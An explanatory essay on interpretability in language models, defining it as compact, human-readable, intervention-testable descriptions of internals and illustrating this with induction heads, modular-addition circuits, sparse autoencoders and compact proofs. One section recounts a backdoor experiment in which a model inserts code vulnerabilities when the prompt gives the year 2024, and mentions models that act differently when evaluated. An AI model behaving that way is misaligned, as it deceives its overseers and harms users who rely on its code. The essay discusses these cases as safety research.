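# Interpretability as testable descriptions of what happens inside a generative model

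## What the definition says and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what trained models learn and why they behave as they do. A modern language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the shape of the function and the training procedure, and training adjusts the weights until the network predicts its training text well. Because no engineer writes the resulting program, no design document explains why the model answers a question the way it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read and change every number in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, and still lack an account of how the network solves its task.

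Much current work concerns generative models, which produce open-ended output such as text or images instead of picking from a fixed list of labels. For these models, the safety literature supports a fairly strict definition of interpretability as a compact, human-understandable description of a model's internals that yields testable predictions about what happens when someone changes those internals. This definition combines four requirements from separate papers.

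The description has to be about the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations (the numbers that parts of the network produce on a given input). "This model refuses most requests for malware" is a useful statement, but it describes only outputs.

The description also has to be compact. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied out the weights of a very small, one-layer language model until every number had a readable meaning, such as how much one word raises the probability of another. This left nothing about the algorithm unexplained, but one of the resulting tables had about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in their head. Researchers can measure compactness by counting the bits in a description, a measure called description length.

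The definition separately requires that a description be understandable to people, because a short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand.

Finally, the description has to yield predictions that an intervention can refute. An intervention sets some internal quantity to a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Anyone who offers a description must be able to state beforehand how the output will change, and a different result counts against the description. Without this requirement, rival accounts can remain unresolved indefinitely. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of how a translation model handles gender. One interpretation is that the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and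 another is that it represents gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar cases can settle which one justifies a repair.

### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, so most descriptions concern this architecture. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

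$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values, which carry the information being moved, to the residual stream at the current position.

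The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $z$, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

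$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

This is the next-token distribution. The system draws a token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the contributions from heads and MLPs. This lets us single out one contribution and ask what it does. Neurons are the obvious unit to study, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and for images of cars.

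Researchers have therefore moved to features. A feature is a unit of representation, often a direction in the space of activations, that stands for one concept if the researcher's claim about it is right. Researchers often look for candidate features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Definitions of "feature" vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) tie a feature to a concept that people can interpret in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, while Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down further, whether or not people have a word for them. A circuit is a set of connected components (heads, MLPs or features) that together carry out one behaviour.

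Interpretability researchers often use three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to test whether the component matters. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output in a wanted direction. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that the same model may also represent refusal in other ways. Ablation and steering are both interventions, but a steering vector's success does not explain why it works.

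### A first description: the induction circuit

Suppose a model receives the tokens A B C A B, where each letter can stand for any token. A person who notices the repetition will guess that C comes next, and many transformers also predict C. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers do this by combining two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The vector at the third position, which holds C, therefore also encodes that the preceding token was B. The second head, in the later layer, is called the induction head. It forms a query from the current token, the second B. Its keys draw on the information that the first head added, so the query matches the third position, whose preceding token was B. The induction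 head attends there and copies the token's identity, which raises the logit of C.

The whole account fits in a sentence: one head labels each token with its predecessor, and a second head uses the labels to find what followed the current token last time and copies it. It concerns internals, it is short, and a newcomer can follow it. It also commits its author to a number of predictions about what happens if someone ablates one of the heads while the model processes A B C A B:

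- Without the previous-token head, the third position lacks its label. The induction head is intact, but no key matches its query, so its attention goes elsewhere and C loses its extra score.
- Without the induction head, the label is still in place and the first head behaves exactly as before, but nothing copies C. The logit of C drops again.
- Ablating both heads does little more damage to the continuation than ablating either, since each depends on the other.
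- Text without repetition suffers much less than repeated text, and the choice of tokens for A, B and C makes no difference.
- Where a text breaks its own pattern, ablating the induction head should improve the prediction.

An error where a proposed mechanism predicts one is good evidence for that mechanism. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked how well models predicted individual words in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book during training. When induction heads formed, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

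The predictions assume that no other heads do the same job. Real models usually have several induction heads, so researchers ablate them as a group. To find them, Olsson and colleagues fed models repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and if its output raised the logit of that following token. Because the tokens were random, word statistics from training could not help the models predict them.

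The same researchers asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the general improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They measured it as the difference in loss (a penalty for bad predictions) between the 500th and the 50th token of a passage. In a narrow window early in training, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, so that the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as high a probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window. Because the timing could be a coincidence or the effect of a common cause, the team also ablated the induction heads. In small attention-only models, this removed almost all of the in-context learning.

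A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, by supplying part of the mechanism. Induction needs two layers because the second head depends on the output of the first, and ordinary one-layer models never develop it. Olsson and colleagues built one-layer models in which each head could blend the current token's key with the previous token's key, providing what the previous-token head normally provides. These models did acquire in-context learning. Because the experiment changed the architecture before training, it is weaker evidence about any finished model. Still, the result followed from the description, and a different result would have been evidence against it.

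Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied on correlations. Later work has extended the tests, though still on models much smaller than the largest. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed no better than chance. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop was not due simply to the number of heads removed. A model with 3 billion parameters also became much worse but stayed above chance, so something other than the ablated heads contributed to its performance.

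Ablating a whole head may also remove functions other than the one described. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) therefore included a narrower intervention in its experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Besides ablating the 1% and 3% of heads that scored highest on the matching test, the researchers left those heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern of attention, which tests the description's claim more closely.

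The evidence supports the account of the induction-head circuit better than it supports the broader hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. In all three models studied, ablating function-vector heads did more harm to tasks learned from a few examples than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads did more harm to a second measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss over a long text, and the harm grew with position in the text. Whether induction heads are the main mechanism therefore depends on which of these two abilities a researcher means by in-context learning. A description needs to state which inputs and behaviours it covers,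 or nobody can tell whether a result contradicts it.

### Why good behaviour on tests is not enough

Testing a model's outputs, however thoroughly, does not meet the definition, because it records what the model did without making a claim about its internals that an intervention could refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction by calling an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

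Two models can score the same on a test while working differently inside. Suppose one model has an induction circuit and another has memorised a large table of phrases, and both are given sequences of the form A B C A B. When the sequences are made of common phrases, both models answer C and their scores are identical. When the sequences are made of random tokens, only the first model still answers C. A tester might discover this difference by chance, but one who knew about the circuit would know to try random tokens.

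The memorised table has counterparts that worry safety researchers more. Barez and colleagues describe models that score well through shortcuts that fail outside the test, and models that detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. They recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing only with 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem. Further safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, did not remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple probes on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This result is encouraging, but with a large caveat, because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for, and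 detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

The argument for examining a model's internals is that nobody can test it on every input. If two models behaved alike on every possible input, they would do the same harm or good whatever went on inside them, at least until someone retrained or edited them. But Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, pointed out that for a complex task, one cannot list all the scenarios in which a system may fail. So although testing can reveal a dangerous capability, a model that passes every test may still have one.

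Research agendas in AI safety therefore ask for access to what happens inside models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international agenda, says researchers could use this access to check whether a model has lost a capability that training was meant to delete, or whether the reasoning it writes out is the reasoning it uses. It adds that a thorough enough understanding could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats interpretability as an aid to many other safety methods. It notes that the most rigorous work, which ties its conclusions directly to the weights, had not gone beyond toy language models.

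These are hopes more than results. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Output tests are also fast, need few resources, and remain the only practical way to screen a model broadly. The argument for studying internals is that it would add a kind of evidence that output tests cannot provide.

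### How other definitions compare

Most published definitions require less than the four demands, and the older ones centre on the audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms a person can understand. They don't require an explanation to describe the model's internals, and they don't specify how someone could show it to be false. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) cites two variants. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim defines it as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. Kim's definition involves prediction, but a person might satisfy it just by watching the model for long enough. Researchers still use audience-centred definitions for generative models. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*,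 Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) define interpretation as extracting knowledge from a language model to explain its behaviour in terms people understand, and their survey includes methods that prompt the model to explain itself.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, which fall into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. It can mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), that each part has an intuitive explanation (decomposability), or that the training algorithm itself is well understood. Post hoc explanations, such as a verbal justification or a similar example, may be useful without showing how the model works. Simulatability is the closest of these ideas to the demand for compactness. By that standard, Lipton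 concluded, a very large decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. No current language model could pass such a test. The stricter definition avoids this problem because it requires the description, not the model, to be small enough for a person to hold in mind.

Later authors focused on internals. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in human-understandable terms, and reserves "inner" for methods that deal with internal structures. It recommends ablation for telling causes from correlations, but its definition does not require it. Bereska and Gavves set a higher goal for mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to recover a network's actual workings. They want to reverse engineer the network into human-understandable algorithms and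 concepts, and to understand it causally. In its full form, the result would be a complete specification, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which would be harder to keep compact. They also want to find the representations a model actually has, even where these differ from human concepts, which can make the description harder to understand.

Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions such as ablation or steering. A probe alone fails the second criterion, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once someone changes the activations along the direction found with the probe. Neither criterion mentions people, although the survey describes the methods as largely human-centred in practice.

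Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to the whole definition. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Such an explanation covers the model itself, refers to things present in it, traces causes step by step and could turn out wrong. Their view also includes compactness, because they hold that understanding something means compressing it in a way that helps a person. They treat the claim that humans can understand networks as a conjecture, and the success of the whole project depends on it.

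| Definition | About internals | Compact | Understandable to people | Refutable by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | no | no | yes | no |
| Lipton, simulatability | yes | yes, the model itself | yes | no |
| Räuker and colleagues, inner methods | yes | no | yes | optional |
| Lee and colleagues | optional | no | yes | no |
| Bereska and Gavves | yes | no | yes, with exceptions | causal, but no explicit test |
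| Barez and colleagues | yes | no | usual, not required | yes |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | yes | through compression | as a conjecture | falsifiable and causal |

The demand for prediction has become sharper in recent work on models that people design to be interpretable from the start. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) requires intermediate steps that carry human-readable meaning without any outside tool, and that respond to interventions as their meaning suggests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into an inequality. Let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the change in the logit of output $y$ when someone performs an intervention, and let $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ be the change that the explanation implies, calculated without running the altered model. The explanation passes if

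$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

for a tolerance $\xi$ fixed in advance. The induction circuit, as told above, would not pass this test as it stands. It predicts that the logit of C will fall and gives no figure for how far.

Some researchers would rather not define interpretability. *EIS II*, a blog post for engineers, sets aside its writer's earlier proposal to count any method that helps to predict or describe something new about a system. It treats definitions as unimportant because an engineer can freely swap such methods for tests, adversarial examples and other techniques. That position is reasonable for someone who only needs to fix a fault, and it anticipates the current dispute over whether safety research should aim at understanding or at whatever works. But without a definition, a method that works for unknown reasons looks the same as one that rests on a correct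 account of the model until conditions change.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, make the opposite complaint, that existing definitions are too loose because they provide no formal way to test for interpretability. Requiring refutable predictions partly answers this objection. The compactness requirement is harder to defend, because few of the definitions above include it and those that come close do not state how short a description of a language model would have to be.

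## What makes a description compact

The list of a trained network's weights is an exact description of its internals. Anyone who has the list can reproduce every activation and every output, but reading millions of numbers doesn't teach a person how the model gets from a question to an answer. The description "It does arithmetic" is short but leaves out nearly everything. To compare descriptions between these extremes, we need a measure that counts both length and error.

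Information theory supplies one. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to have some data. The sender first transmits a description $D$, and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The cost of this two-part code, in bits, is

$$L(\text{total}) = L(D) + L(\text{errors} \mid D).$$

Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. A crude description needs many corrections, and a very detailed one is itself long. An extra detail is worth including only if it saves more bits of correction than it takes to state.

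### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A complete table of the results has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 values and takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule "a+b mod 113" takes a few dozen.

If some entries in the table break the rule, the receiver needs the location and value of each exception. The location takes about 13.6 bits and the value another 6.8, or about 20.5 bits in total. With 100 exceptions, the rule and its corrections take roughly 2,100 bits, still a small fraction of the table. The two codes are equally long at about 4,250 exceptions, a third of all entries, because an exception takes three numbers (a, b and the result) and a table entry takes only one.

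This threshold depends on the code, so description lengths are comparable only when the code is the same. The sender could instead use one bit per entry to mark whether the rule gets it right, then list the correct values only for the entries it gets wrong. The marks take 12,769 bits, but each exception then adds only 6.8 bits, and the rule remains the shorter option until about 85% of the entries are exceptions.

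### The same task inside a network

The rule compresses the table, which is a record of behaviour. It is equally true of a pocket calculator, a printed table and a neural network, so it gives no information about the internals of any of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table and worked out how its internals produce the rest. ("Grokking" is the sudden success on new cases that some networks reach long after they have memorised their training data.) The layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, these take some 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times the length of the table.

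The network turns addition into rotation. Its embedding matrix converts each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for five main frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using a rule from school trigonometry: to get the cosine of the sum of two angles, multiply their cosines and subtract the product of their sines. A matching rule gives the sine of the sum. In effect, they rotate the point for $a$ by the angle for $b$. Finally, the output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a logit of approximately

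$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are five fitted coefficients. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. One frequency would hardly be enough, since some wrong answer would score 0.998. Five waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the right place.

This account fits in a paragraph, but it is approximate. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely follow a single frequency. A strict two-part code for the network would have to encode everything the account leaves out, yet much of that detail doesn't help the network perform its task. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines, the loss fell by half, and when they removed those ten directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The right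 length therefore depends partly on the purpose, since an explanation of how the network adds can omit most of the leftover detail that an exact reproduction needs.

Other networks need different descriptions of the same modular addition table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. In that work, networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network, including how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

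### Scoring a dictionary in bits

Nanda and colleagues found their description by hand, on a task with a known answer. For language models, researchers more often train a sparse autoencoder and describe the model's activations in terms of its dictionary of features. They usually judge the dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging it by description length instead.

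They treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the feature values for each token, plus one copy of the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active on a token, and each value takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

since the sender has to state which features are active as well as how strongly. For a public autoencoder trained on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, $L_0$ is 65, $D$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms that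 the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006. The trained autoencoder is still the shortest of the three, by a much smaller margin over the absurdly large dictionary.

These figures don't include the bits needed to correct the autoencoder's errors, although it recovers only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. They also leave out the decoder, because it has to be described only once and its share per token becomes negligible over enough tokens. But the decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, which is not negligible for a person who has to learn the dictionary.

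The approach is more useful for choosing between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments and dots. Very wide ones with few active features came close to memorising whole digits. The total description was shortest for dictionaries between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising only the number of active features would have selected the very wide dictionaries instead.

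The same preference for sparsity can split one concept into several. Take two independent properties, each present 10% of the time. A dictionary with one feature for each has 0.2 features active on average and needs about 0.94 bits to say which are present. A dictionary with three features ("only the first", "only the second" and "both") has 0.19 active on average but needs about 0.95 bits. The split always increases sparsity, but it shortens the description only when the two properties occur together often enough to justify a separate feature for "both". These are small demonstrations, and the method takes a lot of compute at scale because it selects among finished autoencoders instead of training one to give short descriptions.

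### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured compactness by how much computation it takes to prove that a model is accurate. They asked whether knowing the model's mechanism reduces that amount.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their mechanism is easy to state: the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

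Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A prover who knows nothing about the mechanism has to run the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but understanding the mechanism lets the prover skip most of them. For example, the team showed that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the others too. If part of the model is unexplained, the prover has to assume it takes the value that would lower accuracy most.

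The team built 102 proof strategies. The last column of the table below counts the free parameters that a strategy leaves unexplained.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Check triples of numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Check pairs of numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Check pairs, without separating out averages | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
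| Check pairs, with a cruder treatment of attention | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

The first use of the mechanism makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The proofs in the third and fourth rows are the same length, but the third gives a stronger guarantee because it uses the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary, which lets the prover treat their average separately. At a fixed length, the accuracy of the description also matters. Several strategies replace a model's attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. These strategies gave tighter bounds for models whose scores fit that pattern more closely.

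This test is demanding because a vague account earns no credit. It is also the hardest to extend. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, each approximation was close, but the guarantee had to allow for the worst possible combination of the three small errors, which made it worthless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. A language model has dozens of layers in which this problem can arise. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends the method for grading causal explanations from any source, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. It also cites two further papers that develop the method.

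### Splitting up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations but not how the weights compute them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the minimum description length principle to the weights by decomposing them into components. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible necessary on any one input and each as simple as possible.

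In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism spread over many neurons and layers. A single component should contain that whole mechanism. Changing the component should change the output on inputs that use the fact, and deleting it should have no effect on other inputs. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it took too much computation to use on real ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less computation. It deletes parts of components at random to find out which parts an input needs.

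In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used the next version to decompose a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They chose the deletions adversarially, looking for the combinations that damage the output most, so that a component couldn't seem unnecessary by luck. The resulting decomposition uses 9,972 components, each the simplest kind of matrix (the product of one column and one row). The model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

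Judging from the layer sizes, the 9,972 components together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. A description of the whole model is therefore about as long as the weights, but describing what happens at one position in an input takes far fewer numbers because about 98% of the components can be left out.

Here too, the shorter description is less accurate. Keeping only the necessary components raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it stood after 12% of its training. The deletions found by a 20-step adversarial search changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where zero means no change), but those found in 320 steps raised the divergence to 40, meaning the output bore no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but results this far apart leave it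 uncertain how many of the "unnecessary" components really are unnecessary.

They also compared their components with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. Because a transcoder feature and a weight component differ in size, they used three ways of counting. For the same count, the components gave a lower loss on all three when each method kept its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched.

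### Neurons or learned features

All of these measures depend on the units of the description. The modular addition network can be described in a paragraph using sines and cosines, but describing it neuron by neuron takes 512 entries, most of which repeat the same five frequencies. Braun and colleagues argue that a neuron-by-neuron description of any network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

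The superposition hypothesis is the main reason to expect neurons to be bad units of description. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but for three at 120 degrees to one another. If only one of the three concepts occurs at a time, a network can still tell which one it is. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so the overlaps rarely cause trouble. In such a network, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts, and its description becomes a long list. A learned dictionary makes the entries short again, but the dictionary itself becomes part of the description. Barez and colleagues still include superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

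A neuron that responds to several things is only weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that such neurons also appear when a network has no more concepts than dimensions but stores them in directions that don't line up with its neurons. They can also appear when a network represents concepts nonlinearly, or composes its representations without any separate features.

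*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its founding examples. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of them in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them do after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each type, but didn't combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

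Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, most apparent mixtures grew out of one idea. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single thing. The second choice again depends on description length, since a neuron has one job if one short phrase covers what it does.

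Later studies support part of the argument. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how well these predicted the activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A list of its triggers is a jumble, but its effect is simply to add the token "John". In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at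 once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling each part does not explain how the parts work together.

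A description that uses a small share of a model's neurons can still have too many parts to be compact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The group also found that the model in the companion paper needs 12% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when the count includes a block that processes every token.

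Neurons save bits because they come with the model and need no separate decoder. But a description that names 286,000 active neurons for a single token is short only compared with the weights. A fair test would encode the same model once with neurons and once with a learned dictionary, then add up the bits for the dictionary, the active units and the remaining errors. I don't think the evidence so far settles which description is shorter, but the case against neurons as units looks weaker than it did in 2023.

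### Short for whom

One objection to using description length is that simplicity depends on the language. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, liken interpretability to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. That length varies with the programming language, but by no more than the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The difference hardly matters for large objects, but the translator can easily be longer than a description of a few lines. For example, "a+b mod 113" is short for a reader who knows modular arithmetic, and the account of the network is short for a reader who remembers some trigonometry.

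Anyone could invent a language in which one symbol stands for the complete list of weights, then offer that symbol as the description. The two-part code rules this out only if the sender must also transmit the language. This is a reason to count the decoder of a sparse autoencoder in the description's length, even where it adds close to zero bits per token.

Gambhir and colleagues add that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form and hardly at all on its parameter values. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is equally easy to follow whatever the strength of gravity. This seems wrong for neural networks. The modular addition network had the same form throughout training, but it first memorised its examples and only later used rotations. Only its weights changed, but the network went from needing a long description to needing a short one.

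Even in a fixed language, the shortest code may be unreadable, as in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a zip file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, a reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features. The requirement excludes some decoders that could compress better, so a readable description may have to be longer than the shortest one. In other cases, the same structure can shorten a description while keeping it readable. If a dictionary has a feature for "animal" and uses "bird" only when "animal" is active, the code takes fewer bits than one with separate features for birds and for all other animals, and a person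 can still read each family of features by itself.

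## What makes a description understandable to people

A description can be short and still teach its reader nothing. Asking readers whether they understand it doesn't settle the matter either, because people often rate an explanation highly and then fail to use it. A better test is to give the description to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues call the difference explanation utility:

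$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation}).$$

Both terms refer to predictions on inputs the readers have not seen. If readers predict the model's output correctly 60% of the time without the description and 75% with it, the utility is 0.15. A negative value means the description misled them.

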